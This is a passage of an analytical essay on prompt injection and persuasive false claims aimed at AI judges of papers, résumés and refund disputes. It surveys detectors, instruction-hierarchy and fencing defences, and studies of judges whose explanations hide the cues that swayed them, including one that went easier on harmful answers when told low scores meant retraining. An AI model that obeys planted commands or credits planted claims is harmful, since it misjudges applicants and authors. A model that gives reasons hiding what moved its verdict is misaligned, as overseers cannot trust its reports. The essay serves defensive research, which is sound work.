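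The best commands flipped 92% of Jev's decisions, so training against orders can't fully explain its behaviour. Those commands did more than tell Jev to ignore its rules. Hu and colleagues' example is worded as a clarification and combines an order with a false claim that the criteria for a good answer have been updated. A model can learn to recognise a blunt demand for a certain answer, but it may have no way to know whether the operator has updated the criteria. If this is why the attack works, the most effective commands succeed partly because they contain a claim, and sorting attacks into two separate kinds obscures this.

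### Where commands still win

An attacker who wants a large and exact change is better off with a command, provided that the model follows it. When a command led GPT-4o-mini to raise a low-rated paper's rating, the new rating was almost always 8 or more. Gemini 3 Flash gave 8 or more to over nine in ten of the low-rated papers whose ratings it raised. By comparison, Yang and colleagues' repeated rewriting of whole papers raised ratings by an average of 1.21 points. Hiding a one-line command also takes much less work than rewriting and needs no feedback from the reviewer.

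Commands gave more control over Jev too. Tailored commands presented as changes to the task moved 92% of multiple-choice decisions to the attacker's chosen answer, while flawed reasoning moved 71%. Among attacked answers that still met a fixed confidence threshold, 98% were wrong when the attacker had claimed to change the task, compared with 82% for flawed reasoning and 41% for an outsider's opinion. A confidence check is therefore least useful against the strongest commands.

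The penalties for using a command can outweigh these advantages. Baumann and colleagues note that most conferences forbid hidden instructions and reject a paper without review if they find one, while an author can openly use AI to rewrite a paper without breaking any current policy. With GPT-5.4 as the reviewer, a hidden instruction raised fewer than 2% of low-rated papers to a score of 8 or more, so an author would risk rejection for very little benefit.

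## Whether claims and framing can be detected

In November 2026, the publisher Taylor & Francis confirmed that it had retracted a biomedical engineering paper containing instructions for an AI reviewer to write a positive review. The publisher said the instructions breached its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Such instructions are damning whatever the quality of the science, because a research paper has no legitimate reason to include them.

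Command wording is also easy to search for. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a preprint with a similar command in tiny print, coloured to match the graph behind it. The researcher Nick Brown found the command by searching Google Scholar for such prompts, opening the file and looking for the word "Ignore". The journal version doesn't contain the command.

Claims rarely leave a trace as obvious as command wording, and an abstract rewritten to impress a model can pass as ordinary editing. A detector can also look for text that human readers can't see or for an effect on the model's verdict.

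### Searching for command wording

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a simple detector that looks for sentences whose main verb has no subject, which are usually orders, and flags any text with more than one. But one of the paper's examples of an order is "Leave the UK", a political opinion that someone might honestly submit to a public consultation. The detector would also miss a statement that an expert has approved the text, because its verb has a subject.

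Other detectors learn from examples of attacks, and they can miss attacks that don't sound harmful. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three of them on harmlessly worded instructions hidden inside ordinary documents. ProtectAI-v2 gave these an average attack probability of 0.070, and two sizes of Prompt-Guard-2 gave 0.005 and 0.003. The Prompt-Guard-2 scores depended mainly on how harmful the request sounded. A request for a good mark doesn't sound harmful, so a detector like this could miss even a direct command to a judge model.

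### What applicants hide in real résumés

The best evidence on real documents comes from a study of 196,682 résumés that Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026. The recruitment company hireEZ supplied 83,277 from its applicant-matching product, covering July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019. The researchers' detector flagged 993 résumés in the first set (1.19%) and 1,037 in the second (0.91%).

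A language model then sorted the hidden text by type. It found no instruction in 90.5% of the flagged résumés from the matching product and 95.7% of those from the tracking systems. Lists of skills were the most common insertion. Others included invented experience, credentials and requirements copied from the job advertisement. Some of the text classed as instructions consisted of claims, since that category includes false notes that the applicant has already been approved for the next stage.

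According to the study's abstract, hidden insertions have become noticeably more common over the past one to two years, but the detailed results are less clear. In the tracking-system data, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The rate in the matching product also fell, from about 1.5% to 1.0%, although the number of flagged résumés kept growing because more people applied. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of getting caught caused the fall. Applicants were already hiding skills in 2019, when the likely target was keyword-search software.

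The researchers also tried three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés from the matching product, 100 of which contained hidden insertions. We can calculate the number of false alarms from the published rates. Precision is the share of flagged résumés that contained an insertion.

| Detector | How it works | Insertions found (of 100) | Other résumés flagged (of 9,900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
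| PromptArmor | Asks a language model whether the text is contaminated | 7 | 5 | 58.3% |
| PromptGuard | Uses a classifier trained on known attacks | 5 | 6 | 45.5% |
| DataSentinel | Uses a model trained to react strongly to planted instructions | 87 | More than 9,000 | 0.9% |

DataSentinel found the most insertions only because it flagged almost everything. Flagging all 10,000 résumés would have found every insertion, with a precision of 1%.

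PromptArmor and PromptGuard look for instructions, and most of these insertions had none. A hidden list of programming tools has the same words as a visible list on an honest résumé, so a detector that reads only the extracted text has nothing to tell them apart. Bayes' rule shows how little the wording helps. Suppose a phrase appears in a share h of the résumés with hidden insertions and a share v of the others. If 1% of all résumés have insertions, then

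P(insertion | phrase) = 0.01h / (0.01h + 0.99v)

If the phrase is equally common in both groups, the probability stays at 1%. If it appears in 90% of the résumés with insertions and 30% of the others, the probability rises only to 2.9%. The phrase would have to be 99 times as common in résumés with insertions for the probability to reach 50%. An order to ignore earlier instructions could easily meet that standard, but a mention of Python couldn't. Requirements copied from the advertisement are somewhat easier to detect because the employer can compare the two texts, but honest applicants borrow the advertisement's wording too.

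### Comparing the page with the extracted text

Unlike honest text, hidden text is invisible to a person looking at the page. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors based on this difference, both using GPT-5.

The Hybrid Cascade Detector and the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer both look for hidden text, without checking whether its claims are true. The Hybrid Cascade Detector first uses fixed rules to flag type smaller than four points, text that nearly matches its background, and text that leaves almost no visible ink. It then gives GPT-5 only the flagged excerpts to judge whether someone hid them on purpose. The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer has GPT-5 compare images of the pages with all the text that software extracted from the file, to find words missing from the images.

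Both detectors processed 62,029 résumés, and the researchers checked samples of the results by hand.

| Result | Résumés | Checked | Deliberately hidden text found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the Hybrid Cascade Detector flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

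Overall precision was 86.1% for the Hybrid Cascade Detector and 92.7% for the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer. The Hybrid Cascade Detector raised false alarms over things like decorative text and leftover watermarks, while the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer sometimes flagged plainly visible text as hidden. The researchers used the Hybrid Cascade Detector for the full count because it cost about a hundredth of a cent per résumé, while the other cost more than a cent.

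Comparing the page with the extracted text also removes the need to anticipate every hiding method. *PhantomLint* (2025) lists several, including invisible rendering modes, images placed over text, and text outside the visible area of the page. A rule about font size would miss all of these. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) points out that checking only the embedded text can miss an attack in an image, while checking only the page image can miss text hidden in the file.

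The 1% figure is less certain than it looks. Zhang and colleagues call it a conservative lower bound, but about 14% of the Hybrid Cascade Detector's alarms were false. If that rate holds for both sets of résumés, about 1,750 of the 2,030 alarms were correct, or 0.9% of the total. The detectors may also have missed many résumés. A sample of 100 turned up no misses, but that is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, the detectors would have missed roughly 1,800 of the 61,151 résumés, more than twice as many as either detector flagged.

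The test of general-purpose detectors used 100 insertions that both of the researchers' own detectors had flagged and a person had confirmed. The test therefore can't show what those two detectors miss or fairly compare them with the other three. The study also had no data on hiring decisions, so we don't know whether any of the insertions helped an applicant.

### Hidden commands and visible claims

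None of these counts includes false claims in ordinary visible type. Barach's argument that attackers face a "concealment dilemma" helps explain why such claims are a different problem. An attacker can reword a command to get past a wording filter and leave it visible to get past a check for hidden text, but then any human reader might notice it.

Barach tested a detector, ResumeShield, on 72 synthetic résumés with planted commands, half of which paraphrased familiar attacks to avoid detection. ResumeShield caught all 64 concealed commands but only four of the eight in plain text, and the four it missed were all paraphrases. Barach wrote both the commands and the detector, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

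The argument depends on the attacker using a command, and every planted text in the test was a command. A false certificate printed in black type under "Qualifications" will pass both kinds of check, as will self-praise or a favourable explanation for a career gap.

Checking for hidden text is still useful against false credentials, because it leads applicants to put them in visible text, where an interviewer can ask about them. The fall in hidden insertions after 2024 therefore may not mean that résumés became more honest, since applicants could have moved the same claims into visible text, where the detector would not count them.

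Barach notes that unusual formatting often comes from the templates and software people have available, so false alarms may affect some groups more than others. Barach therefore recommends sending flagged résumés to a person instead of rejecting them automatically.

### Testing how the verdict responds

Another approach is to test how the judge responds to the text, regardless of how the text looks. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this when the judge has a correct answer to mark against. The judge marks each submission twice, once with the correct answer and once with a deliberately false one, such as "Penguin" for a question about the name of a singer's backing group.

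An honest correct submission should pass the first marking and fail the second. If it passes both, the judge evidently isn't using the answer it was given, and the method flags an attack. Liu and colleagues call this a blind attack and define it as one in which

verdict ⊥ a | q, s

This means that once we know the question q and the submission s, changing the reference answer a makes no difference to the verdict.

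A July 2025 test of the method used 600 questions from six datasets. The attacker submitted a reworded version of the question instead of an answer.

| Judge model | Attacks accepted in normal marking | Attacks flagged by double marking | Honest correct answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2% | 98.0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 95.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.2% | 75.2% | 62.5% |
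| Gemma 3 12B | 80.2% | 77.7% | 4.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.7% | About 35% | 13.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.8% | 40.5% | 2.8% |

The judge's instructions make these results hard to interpret. The instructions for normal marking were to accept a submission that "aligns with the question", which a reworded question arguably does. The instructions for the second marking were to accept such a submission even if it was a paraphrase. A judge that accepted the attack both times may only have been following its instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether double marking would catch other attacks.

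Testing a submission against an unrelated reference answer would probably miss many claims, because it can catch only those strong enough to make the judge accept the submission even then. Suppose a student answers 41 when the correct answer is 42, and a note saying that an expert approved the answer persuades the judge to accept it. The judge would still reject 41 if the reference answer were "Penguin", so the method would record the student's answer as correct.

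The method also needs a correct answer to replace, which a résumé or research paper doesn't have. An operator could instead query the judge again without the outsider's text, but removing a genuine qualification would change the verdict too.

### Whether a judge's reasons mention the cue

Many judge models explain their verdicts, so an operator might hope to detect the influence of claims and framing by reading the explanations. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Judge Who Never Admits* by extending the label-swapping experiment from *The Silent Judge* to six judge models and more kinds of label. Each test used 100 pairs of texts, either answers to factual questions or pieces of creative writing.

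| Judge model | Labels | Material | Shift in choices (percentage points) | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Expert or unknown source | Factual | 18 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Written in 2025 or 1950 | Creative | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Creative | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Written in 2025 or 1950 | Factual | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Factual | 3 | 46% |

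Judges often failed to mention labels that had a large effect on their choices, and Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in nearly half of its explanations even though that label had almost no effect on its choices. A judge's explanation is therefore unreliable evidence of whether a label affected its choice. One possible cause is the output format, which listed the choice before the reason. If the judge wrote them in that order, the reason couldn't have influenced the choice.

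A model's explanation can also change when its verdict doesn't. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (May 2026), Tapwal, Kumar and Maple asked five small open models to compare two summaries that said the same thing in different words. They varied the labels, for example by swapping which summary supposedly came from a language model. When Mistral 7B's verdict stayed the same, about 43% of its explanations used language that fitted the label. For three of the other models, the figure was 10% or less.

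The study's headline scores for how much the explanations changed are hard to accept at face value. They ranged from about 0.75 to 0.81, where 0 means identical and 1 means as different as possible. Each score is (1 − c)/2, where c is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of two explanations. The scores therefore imply a similarity of −0.50 to −0.62, which would be strange for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts. The study also gives no confidence intervals.

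In another test in the study, one closer to framing, the researchers rewrote one summary in a more confident tone without changing its facts. Between 48% and 67% of the judges' explanations then contained language that matched the change. The researchers suspected that judges were rewarding certainty and describing it as precision. An operator reading such an explanation would see an ordinary comment about quality, with no sign that the tone had affected the verdict.

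A model that writes out its reasoning before deciding may still not reveal that a claim influenced its decision. In *Context Over Content* (April 2026), Gupta, Nair and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as a judge of other models' answers. They added a sentence to the judge's instructions about the consequences of its scores, such as retraining for models that scored badly. In the most affected case, the share of subtly harmful answers that the judge called unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. Gupta and colleagues report that none of 4,560 reasoning traces mentioned the consequences.

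The count of zero may mean that the search of the traces didn't work properly. The researchers looked for a list of words and phrases that included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which we would expect to appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful advice. Even a working search could have missed a paraphrase. The added sentence was also in the operator's instructions, where an applicant or author normally couldn't put it.

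Explanations from newer judges seem to reveal more about some cues. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) examined explanations from judges including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a judge preferred an answer with citations, its explanation consistently described that answer as better supported or easier to verify. But some explanations mentioned the citations even when the judge declared a tie, so a judge can notice a cue without giving it weight. An operator can use these comments to choose which cues to test, for example by removing the citations and checking whether the verdict changes.

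Asking the judge whether a text contains an attack doesn't solve the problem either, because a model can detect an attack when asked and still follow it during a task. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) gave 15 models web pages with planted instructions, once with a task to carry out and once with a request to detect attacks. When a model followed a planted instruction during the task, it identified the attack in the detection test 74% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 both detected and followed the instruction on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5. These were commands, which are easier to recognise than claims, so even if a judge could spot a misleading claim when asked, that would be weak evidence that it ignores such claims when scoring.

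## Whether instruction-hierarchy defences address claims

An operator who can't tell a misleading claim from an honest one can still try to limit how outside text affects the model's verdict. Most defences against command injection do this by telling or training the model not to follow outside instructions, so nobody has to recognise the attack first. A claim contains no instruction, so its effect on the verdict depends on how the model has learned to treat the rest of the outside text.

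### What the defences teach

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. It ranks the sources in a prompt, typically with the operator first, then the user, then documents and tool outputs. The model learns to ignore an instruction that conflicts with one from a higher-ranked source. For example, if the operator tells the model to score a résumé on experience and the résumé contains an instruction to give full marks, the model should still score it on experience.

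StruQ, short for structured queries, puts the operator's instructions and the outside data in separate channels. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers, one good and one bad. Spotlighting needs no training because it only marks the outside text and explains the mark in the prompt. More recent methods put the mark inside the model. AIR (2025), for example, adds a signal for each source's rank at every layer. *Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) trains small add-on networks that alter the model's internal state only at the marked words, so an attacker can't forge or remove the mark by typing.

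| Defence | What the model is given | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Conflicting instructions from sources of different rank | It ignores the lower-ranked instruction |
| StruQ | Instructions and data, divided by symbols that only the operator can use | It follows instructions only from the operator's channel |
| SecAlign | A planted instruction and two answers, one obeying the operator and one obeying the attacker | It prefers the answer that obeys the operator |
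| Spotlighting | Outside text between markers, or with a marker in place of every space | It obeys nothing in the marked text |
| Semantic Overlays | Marked passages, some with a planted instruction | It answers as if the planted instruction were absent and still uses the passage |

All five define success as not obeying a planted order. A common test of StruQ and SecAlign plants an order to print a particular word and counts the attack as successful if the response begins with that word. A model could get a perfect score on this test even if it treated every false statement in the document as true.

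Penman's training goes further and teaches the model to keep using the marked text. When a passage contains no planted instruction, the training target is the answer the model would have given without the mark. Other examples ask the model to quote the marked passage exactly. After training, Qwen3.5-9B answered planted questions 1.2% of the time, down from 71.7%, and quoted all 500 test passages exactly. But if a marked passage were a boastful résumé with no planted instruction, this training would teach the model to respond to the boasts as it would have without the mark.

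OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, also include a chain of command, which OpenAI describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply when the company, developers and users disagree. Each instruction has an authority level. The October 2026 revision updated the chain of command and added guidance on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Authority levels determine which instruction a model should follow, but not how much of a résumé it should believe.

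### A fence that the simulated judge always respects

Barach tried to measure how much separation contributes by switching parts of ResumeShield on and off and testing it against 72 attacks, all of them planted commands. ResumeShield separates the candidate's text by putting markers around it and adding an operator's instruction never to follow anything between the markers. Its other parts are filters that delete hidden text, clean up disguised characters and redact anything that resembles an instruction.

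| Parts of the defence in use | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Redacting instructions | 61.1% |
| Removing hidden text | 33.3% |
| All three filters | 16.7% |
| The fence alone | 0% |
| The fence and all three filters | 0% |

The zero for the fence follows from how Barach built the simulated judge. The program sets aside the fenced text and the operator's instructions, then searches the remaining text for orders. It awards 100 points if it finds one and otherwise scores the fenced text on merit. When all the candidate's text is inside the fence, nothing is left to search, so no order can succeed.

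Barach expects real models to respect a fence only partially, so the claim that separation would still beat filtering depends on how often they follow fenced orders. If the filters worked as well on real attacks as they did in Barach's study, the fence alone would beat them only if the model followed fenced orders less than 16.7% of the time. Models not trained to respect a fence can do much worse. When Penman used spotlighting on Qwen3.5-9B, one set of planted orders still succeeded 84.1% of the time, compared with 99.0% without any defence. Another set succeeded only 3.1% of the time, but its rate without a defence was just 6.5%. So Barach's ranking may hold for models trained to respect a fence and fail for others.

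### Why a claim might get through

An instruction hierarchy determines which instruction a model should follow when instructions conflict. If an applicant writes in a résumé that the model must give full marks, that conflicts with the operator's rubric, and the model should follow the rubric. But there is no conflict to resolve if the applicant writes that they are outstanding, because the operator asked for an assessment of the applicant and the sentence offers one. A model could follow the operator's instructions perfectly and still give that sentence too much weight.

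Wang and colleagues make the same argument about LEVER's comments: defences that target instructions find none there.

An operator could extend the hierarchy to claims by ranking sources according to how far the model should believe them, for example by putting a shop's order records above a customer's account of the order. Training a model not to obey marked text might also make it trust that text less. Experiments with prompts give some evidence on ranking sources. The effect of training is harder to assess, because the tests of claims described below used prompts and software checks and didn't compare the same model before and after StruQ, SecAlign or hierarchy training.

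### Prompt defences against LEVER

Wang and colleagues tried four prompt defences on Jev 1.13.0. They first replayed the 75 sets of comments that had flipped its decisions when it had no defence. They then reran the whole attack on about 60 cases to search for comments that worked despite the defence.

| Defence | What the prompt tells Jev | Stored attacks blocked | Flips in the rerun, without and with the defence |
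|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | The comments are unverified opinions and must not change the answer | 41 of 75 (55%) | 20 and 14 (30% fewer) |
| Markers around the comments | Obey nothing between the markers | 43 of 75 (57%) | 20 and 14 (30% fewer) |
| A marker in place of every space | Marked text is untrusted and must not change the facts, question or answer | 37 of 75 (49%) | 21 and 16 (24% fewer) |
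| Task repeated after the comments | Answer from the original record only | 31 of 75 (41%) | 21 and 13 (38% fewer) |

Three of these prompts already tell Jev not to treat the comments as evidence, as the first reply recommends, and not to obey them. The markers around the comments come with an instruction only not to obey them, yet they blocked as many stored attacks as the other prompts. If Jev had understood the prompts and acted on them, we would expect the broader instructions to work better against comments that give no orders.

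The replay may also exaggerate how much the defences help. LEVER had tuned each set of comments to one exact prompt, so almost any change to that prompt might spoil some of them. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length would have shown how many comment sets fail for this reason, but Wang and colleagues didn't include such a control. The rerun is a better test because the attack can adjust to the new prompt. Most of the defences lost about half their effect in the rerun, but the remaining reductions were statistically significant, so the defences help somewhat. The differences between the defences are too small to rank them with so few cases.

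The five smaller models in the study were mostly worse at discounting the comments. Wang and colleagues replayed the attacks that had worked on each model, and the table shows how many were blocked.

| Model | Stored attacks | Plain instruction | Markers around the comments | A marker in place of every space | Task repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| laya | 29 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| kev-0.8B | 52 | 3 | 6 | 27 | 13 |
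| kev-4B | 44 | 15 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| kev-9B | 43 | 17 | 20 | 8 | 18 |
| strands | 57 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 13 |

On strands, a plain instruction not to let the comments change the answer blocked only 2 of 57 attacks. The same instruction blocked 6% of attacks on the smallest version of kev, 34% on the middle one and 40% on the largest, so larger models may be better at disregarding a comment when asked. Replacing the spaces with markers showed the opposite pattern and worked best on the smallest version, perhaps only because the markers made the comments harder for a small model to read. An operator can't assume that the best prompt for one model will suit another.

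These results don't cover trained defences. Wang and colleagues left them out because training requires access to a model's weights, which TypeSafe doesn't provide for Jev. Someone could still apply SecAlign or hierarchy training to the five smaller models, which run locally, and repeat the attack.

### Ranking the sources in a refund dispute

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, built 90 cases of what they call task tampering, in which an attacker tries to corrupt the result of an AI agent's existing task without giving it a new one. The cases are set in an office, a software project and an online marketplace. In every case, the user's request identifies the record or procedure that should decide the matter. In one, the agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The shop's order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence contains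 text meant to raise the refund to $1,074.99.

They count outside text as an injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, whether or not it contains an order. For each case, they wrote up to three versions of each of six kinds of text, all aimed at the same harmful result. Five models acted as agents, none of them among the strongest today: GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

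The table shows how often each kind of text succeeded, averaged over the five models. The last two columns show results with prompts that rank sources of information. The general prompt ranks the system's configuration above the user and the user above tool outputs, and tells the model to consider where information came from. The specific prompt names the sources to believe in each setting, such as the marketplace's own records over the buyer's or seller's claims, and explains why.

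| What the planted text does | No defence | Marked as outside text | User's request repeated | General ranking | Specific ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demands the outcome | 15.0% | 12.7% | 6.3% | 10.1% | 7.2% |
| Invents a rule | 21.2% | 19.0% | 10.9% | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| Invents a bad consequence | 13.7% | 12.0% | 7.9% | 10.1% | 6.8% |
| Invents a limit on what the agent can do | 19.0% | 17.5% | 12.7% | 13.6% | 10.3% |
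| Misinterprets a displayed figure | 12.4% | 11.5% | 7.4% | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| Misstates a current fact | 18.6% | 18.9% | 15.8% | 15.1% | 11.6% |

The results for marking and repetition fit the argument that such defences miss claims. Repeating the user's request cut the success of demands by more than half, but that of false facts by only 15%. Marking the outside text made no difference to the success of false facts. The six kinds don't divide perfectly into commands and claims, since an attacker can phrase a misreading as an order, but a demand usually reads as a request and a false fact as a statement.

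The specific ranking did much better. It reduced the success of demands by 52%, of misinterpreted figures by 56% and of false facts by 38%. Agents completed 99.3% of their ordinary tasks with it, compared with 95.3% with no defence, so it didn't stop them from using the outside text they needed. This is the best evidence that a hierarchy can cover claims if it ranks information as well as instructions.

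Zhang, Bertran and colleagues expect that the ranking prompts may do less well elsewhere, because the prompts state the principles that the researchers used to build the cases. They put the prompts in an appendix for this reason. The prompts rank the sources in the same order that decides each case, and the specific version also names the authoritative sources. The benefit also varied between models. The specific ranking lowered the overall success rate from 11.1% to 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 23.2% to 17.1% for DeepSeek V3.1.

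The cases also include a trusted record that contains the answer, which many real judgments lack. If a buyer's figure contradicts the order record, a model that relies on the record has nothing else to decide. LEVER's comments offer interpretations of the record without contradicting it, so ranking the record above them doesn't establish which interpretation is right. This may partly explain why ranking sources looks more promising in the refund disputes than it did on Jev, although the models and attacks also differed. Résumés are harder still, because the employer often has no second source to rank above them.

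In one of the marketplace cases, a buyer tested a used camera and found that it took about 8 pictures a second instead of the advertised 20. The marketplace's policy treats measurements like this as objective evidence, whatever the buyer or seller says about them. With no defence, a planted directive to refuse the refund failed on all five models, but a plausible but invented report from the manufacturer's service centre succeeded on three. Across all the cases, however, false facts succeeded only 3.6 percentage points more often than demands when there was no defence, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval −3.4 to 10.9).

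The gap is much clearer after filtering. DRIFT, a filter that uses a language model to remove suspicious text before the agent reads it, reduced the success rate of demands to 2.4%, but false facts still succeeded 12.1% of the time and misinterpreted figures 9.5%. With GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completely removed about 80% of the demands but only about 30% of the other two kinds. Both agents were also least likely to call the text manipulative when they resisted false facts or misinterpreted figures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 69% of the time when it resisted a demand.

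Checks on the agent's actions helped even less. Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use and what it may enter into them, lowered the overall success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%. An agent that pays too large a refund is still using the refund tool for its proper purpose, so a rule about which tools it may use does not block the payment.

### What a model loses when it discounts outside text

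A system that trusted no outside text would be safe from all of these attacks but often useless. CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from and allows only trusted sources to set important ones, reduced the attacks' success rate in the same benchmark to 1.3%, but agents using it completed only 13.3% of their ordinary tasks.

*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, June 2026) measured a subtler loss. A model that doesn't obey a planted instruction may have used it as ordinary content or ignored it, and most tests don't distinguish the two. The researchers designed 1,168 examples in which obeying, using and ignoring the planted text each lead to a different answer.

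In one example, the operator asks for a list of all universities in a passage. The passage mentions two, and someone has planted a question in it about which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the question answers "California", and one that ignores it lists only the original two universities. A model that treats the question as content correctly lists all three, since the question is part of the passage.

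The table shows how four defences changed the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. ISE adds each source's rank to the model's representation of the text, ASIDE separates instructions from data inside the model, and DefensiveTokens puts specially trained tokens before the prompt.

| Defence | Obeyed the planted text | Ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% |
| ISE | 14.0% | 20.3% |
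| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% |

Every defence made the model ignore more of the text it should have used. SecAlign and DefensiveTokens look about equally secure, but DefensiveTokens made the model ignore twice as much of that text. Models without an added defence also ignored text they should have used, to varying degrees. Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed the planted text 14.8% of the time and ignored it 32.3% of the time. None of the 48 set-ups was both highly secure and highly faithful to the text.

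These losses offer some support for the idea that training against orders makes a model trust outside text less. SecAlign more than tripled the share of planted text that Llama ignored, though nobody had trained the model to ignore content. But the planted texts were all questions, sometimes with attack phrases around them. Across all the set-ups, models used a plain question as content without answering it 73.3% of the time. Adding phrases about ignoring earlier instructions made them more likely to skip the text. If models mostly skip text that looks like an attack, a calm sentence about an applicant's achievements would lose little of its influence. Planting plain claims in the same examples would test this.

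Hermon and colleagues also recovered much of the lost text by training a SecAlign model further on ranked answers. Answers that used the planted text as content ranked highest, followed by answers that ignored it, then answers that obeyed it. On editing tasks, which the extra training hadn't included, the share of planted text that the model ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and the model still obeyed less than 1%.

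This is clearly an improvement for an editor or translator. For a judge model, it could make claims more effective, because it rewards the model for including planted text in its answer, which is what someone who adds self-praise to a résumé wants. Ideally, a model reads an order in a résumé as part of the document without obeying it, but self-praise gains its influence by being read as part of the document.

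How much outside text to discount also depends on what the mistakes cost. Hermon and colleagues consider a system that must either keep a suspicious passage or drop it. If keeping a harmful passage costs C_sec and dropping a harmless one costs C_fid, the system should drop the passage when the probability that it is harmful exceeds

C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

The same rule can apply to a claim in a résumé, where a false or misleading claim takes the place of the harmful passage. Suppose an employer considers overlooking a real qualification three times as bad as crediting a false one. The employer should drop a claim only if its chance of being false is above 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, so a claim with a 50% chance of being false should stay. If the employer instead considers crediting a false qualification three times as bad as overlooking a real one, the threshold is 25%, and the employer should drop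 the same claim.

To use this rule, the employer needs a separate probability for each claim, but a mark that shows only who wrote the text is the same for every line of the résumé.

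## Training judges to discount claims, or removing the claims by source

Marking outside text lets a judge model see who wrote it, but the model still has to decide how much to believe. Under the bias view, the solution is to train the judge to make that decision better, whereas under the provenance view, it is to exclude the interested party's unverifiable text from the judgment entirely.

### Warnings and second looks

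In August 2025, Hwang and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, telling Qwen 2.5 14B to ignore any attempt at persuasion and grade only the solution. On the MATH benchmark, the warning weakened some appeals, including consistency and pity, but not identity or reciprocity. They conclude that prompting doesn't solve the problem. But the warning had little to correct. Without it, no single appeal raised the judge's average mark on MATH by more than 0.06 points out of 5, and identity and reciprocity each raised it by about 0.02, so the differences between appeals could easily be noise.

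*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) reports better results from a more demanding prompt, which told an AI agent to check the logic and evidence in another agent's message and identify unsupported or purely rhetorical claims. Agents with this prompt gave in to persuasion clearly less often, even when they ran on models that had been easy to sway. These agents were exchanging arguments, not grading work, so the two results don't directly conflict, but asking a model to check claims may work better than asking it to ignore them.

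Models often seem able to spot a bad claim without using that ability. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found that models correctly identified fabricated statistics 76% to 100% of the time when examining them in isolation. But when models combined several sources to estimate a number, their estimates were similar whether the statistics were fabricated or valid.

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two ways to make judges use this knowledge without training them. For their October 2026 experiments, they took questions with one right and one wrong answer and had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite both. The model added invented citations and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer without changing its claim, and made the right answer casual or hesitant. Two similar sets used assertive wording and polished mathematical formatting. Each set had 500 pairs,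 and the researchers checked 50 from each by hand.

The first method adds a warning to the judge's instructions. For citations, the warning says that references don't make an answer more correct and that an answer without them may still be right. In the second method, self-debiasing, the judge chooses an answer, the same model looks for signs of a named bias in that choice, and the judge chooses again after reading the analysis. For comparison, RBD-8B, a bias-detection model trained by others, wrote the analysis instead. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer when the wrong one had fake citations.

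| Judge model | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-debiasing | Analysis by RBD-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |

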